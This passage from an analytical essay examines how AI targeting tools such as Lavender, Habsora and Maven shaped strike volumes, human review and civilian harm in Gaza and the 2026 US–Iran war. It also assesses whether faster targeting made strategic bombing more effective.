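Russia's nuclear threats affected at least one decision about drones. In September 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite service, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol the following month anyway. Russia responded by suspending its part in an agreement on grain exports, then rejoined it four days later.

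Russia's threats therefore seem to have restrained Ukraine's supporters more than Ukraine, which invaded part of Russia in August 2024. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, while Western governments would lose no territory if Ukraine were defeated. Those governments also had other reasons to move slowly, such as small stocks of missiles, so it is hard to say how much delay the threats caused. Ukraine did not need an ally's permission to use drones it had built itself. Allies helped to keep the United States from using the atomic bomb in Korea, but allies will have less influence over a state that can make its own decisive weapon from commercial parts and software.

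### Gaza: an army with no shortage of targets

The Israeli army has used several AI systems in Gaza. Habsora ("the Gospel") mainly recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates how likely individual people are to belong to an armed group. According to Arab News, analysts who used to produce about 50 targets a year could now produce as many as 100 a day.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the eleven-day war of May 2021, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year. The implied 730-fold increase is misleading because it compares daily output during intense fighting with output over a whole year. The number of targets attacked gives a better comparison. The army reported attacking about 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or roughly 430 a day, compared with between 5,000 and 6,000 in the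 51-day war of 2014, or a little over 100 a day. AI explains only part of this fourfold increase. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the government wanted a much bigger campaign than in 2014.

People dispute how carefully officers checked the AI's suggestions. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published accounts from six intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war an officer might spend 20 seconds on each one before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had reportedly found that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

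The army denied this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent review while officers with hundreds of names to check give each one only a glance. Records of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a suggestion would do much to settle the question, but the army has not released any.

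AI helped Israel find more targets in Gaza. Israel could dominate the territory from the air without it, since Hamas had no air force and hardly any air defences. But in December 2023 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier campaigns, because senior Hamas commanders hid in tunnels as soon as fighting started. With systems like Habsora, the army could find and attack many more junior members. This counts as escalation because the army had mostly left junior members alone before.

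The army still seems to have decided to attack those people before the software made its suggestions. Officers told *+972* that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets, and that the number of names Lavender produced depended on how loosely the army defined a Hamas operative. Commanders also decided how many civilians an attack could kill. Officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks. Without AI the army might have bombed less, or just as much with even poorer information. But a shortage of targets had limited earlier campaigns, and commanders under pressure to do more no longer faced that limit.

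The campaign did not achieve Israel's main aim, set within days of the October 2023 attack, of destroying Hamas as a military and governing force. More than three years later, Israel had only just authorised a pilot deployment of foreign peacekeepers to disarm Hamas, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026).

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

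American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. By 11 March they had hit more than 5,500, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

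Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools. In remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, he said the tools sifted huge amounts of data and could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name any of the tools.

Journalists have since identified one of them as the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture. Staff can use it to find targets, compare plans of attack, judge whether a strike worked and draw up the next list of targets.

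Arquilla calculates that about 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for human judgement on each. This assumes that a single team handled all the targets one after another, but Central Command has many teams, and they had prepared some of the targets before the war. The calculation therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, although there is other evidence that some checks were too quick.

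The pace of American strikes also fell, from about 500 targets a day in the first eleven days to fewer than 300 a day after that, even though the forces still had the software. They may have run short of valuable targets or been saving their missiles. Each target the software finds still needs a weapon. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that the US Navy sought a huge increase in Tomahawk production after using up much of its stock in the war.

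### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The officials attributed the disaster to a series of smaller failures, not to any single decision.

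The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military in 2026.

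AI probably contributed to the error because some Central Command staff expected Maven to notice old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. They also had less time than usual, because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes and that none of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site. The government had reduced the number of these specialists. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. It later added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

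It is still unclear whether Maven suggested the school as a target or only passed on an entry already in the database. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) claims that Bloomberg reported a recommendation by Maven, but other summaries of Bloomberg's work do not mention one. There is no public evidence that the software malfunctioned or ordered the attack. The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its report. In October officials said that the report had been nearly complete for months, but that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

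Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to similar disasters from before the military relied on Maven in this way. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 another killed ten civilians the military had misidentified. Her argument fits what the officials told Bloomberg, since better staffing and one updated record could have saved the school. But AI made it easier to approve a thousand targets quickly, and a mistake in the records was more likely to get through.

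### How Iran widened the war

Iran could not stop the bombing, so it attacked countries in the region. It launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at them in 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). On 1 March a drone that American forces had failed to detect hit a command post in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The US Army judged that its forces had not faced such an intense sustained air attack since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Data centres became targets too, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026).

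Iran did more damage by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. This took few weapons, because shipowners stay away if they think a mine or missile might hit them. In the terms used earlier, Iran looked for a rung of the escalation ladder where it would do better. The United States widened the war in turn by blockading Iran's oil exports after bombing had failed to open the strait (Breaking Defense, 2026).

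A ceasefire stopped the main fighting on 8 April, but the two sides could not agree on lasting terms. Iran wanted guarantees that the United States and Israel would not attack again, according to The Citizen's *Peace efforts stall as US examines latest Iran proposal*. This is a commitment problem, because a government that can bomb thousands of targets at short notice cannot easily prove that it will not do so next year.

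On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to reopen the strait. Eight days later an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship, and American strikes and Iranian attacks on bases in Kuwait and Bahrain followed (The Indian Express, *US and Iran ‘stand down’ on strikes*, 2026). The strikes and attacks stopped on 28 June, but fighting broke out again in July. Holland and Alashray reported that President Trump considered the ceasefire finished (*Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). Another pause began later that month.

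At the start of December 2026, negotiations had been stalled for months. Iran was still demanding that ships use its route through the strait, and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* cites an October CNN report that American plans included dropping the largest American non-nuclear bomb on Iran's energy infrastructure. If Trump approved that, he would be escalating after a first campaign failed to get him what he wanted.

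### Did AI-aided bombing fail?

Arquilla thinks the war shows that AI cannot make strategic bombing succeed. By strategic bombing he means air attacks on an enemy's homeland instead of its army in the field. His *In Iran, air power fails America once again* made the same argument during the fighting. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany and still lost. In 2001 the Taliban held out through weeks of bombing until American aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. Arquilla considers Serbia a partial exception, because it withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of bombing.

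These campaigns failed because the governments under attack were willing to suffer a great deal and bombing alone could not remove them, not because planners were too slow to find targets. Iran's government also survived, and it kept its hold on the strait. The Stimson Center adds that Iran was fighting for its existence while the United States was not. Choosing targets faster does little to change that difference.

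Writing for Just Security, Schmitt takes a more favourable view of air power. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), Schmitt argues that the United States failed to exploit the speed and scale of its first strikes, which gave Iran time to recover and adapt. If so, a better-run campaign might have been decisive. Iran's missile forces may well have benefited from the slower pace after the first eleven days. But Iran closed the strait at the start of the war, when the bombing was heaviest, so it is hard to see how keeping up that pace would have reopened it.

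AI may still have made a larger campaign possible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites reports that American forces hit more targets in the first four days than in six months against the Islamic State group. That comparison overstates the software's effect, because the earlier campaign was against scattered fighters who often lived among civilians, and American leaders wanted it to be limited. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is closer in scale. According to the US Air Force, aircraft hit nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month, without anything like Maven. Most of those were Iraqi troops and equipment, and one target can contain several aim points, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But they show that the United States could already bomb on this scale in 2003.

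AI probably made more difference to how quickly the campaign could start. Staff can spend months preparing target lists by hand for the first day of an air war, but in February 2026 they had to finish in days, with Maven's help. The government had already decided on an overwhelming assault, so AI did not cause that decision. But it may have let leaders decide later, leaving less time for anyone to object or check the targets. Similarly, Azerbaijan used its new drones in 2020 to carry out a decision that had older political causes.

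Arquilla expects AI to help much more in battles between armies and fleets, and his best evidence comes from Ukraine. If he is right, the most useful military AI will also be hard for one country to keep to itself. Drones crash near the front, where enemy soldiers can collect them and engineers can start trying to copy them, whereas the targeting software used against Iran stayed on American computers.
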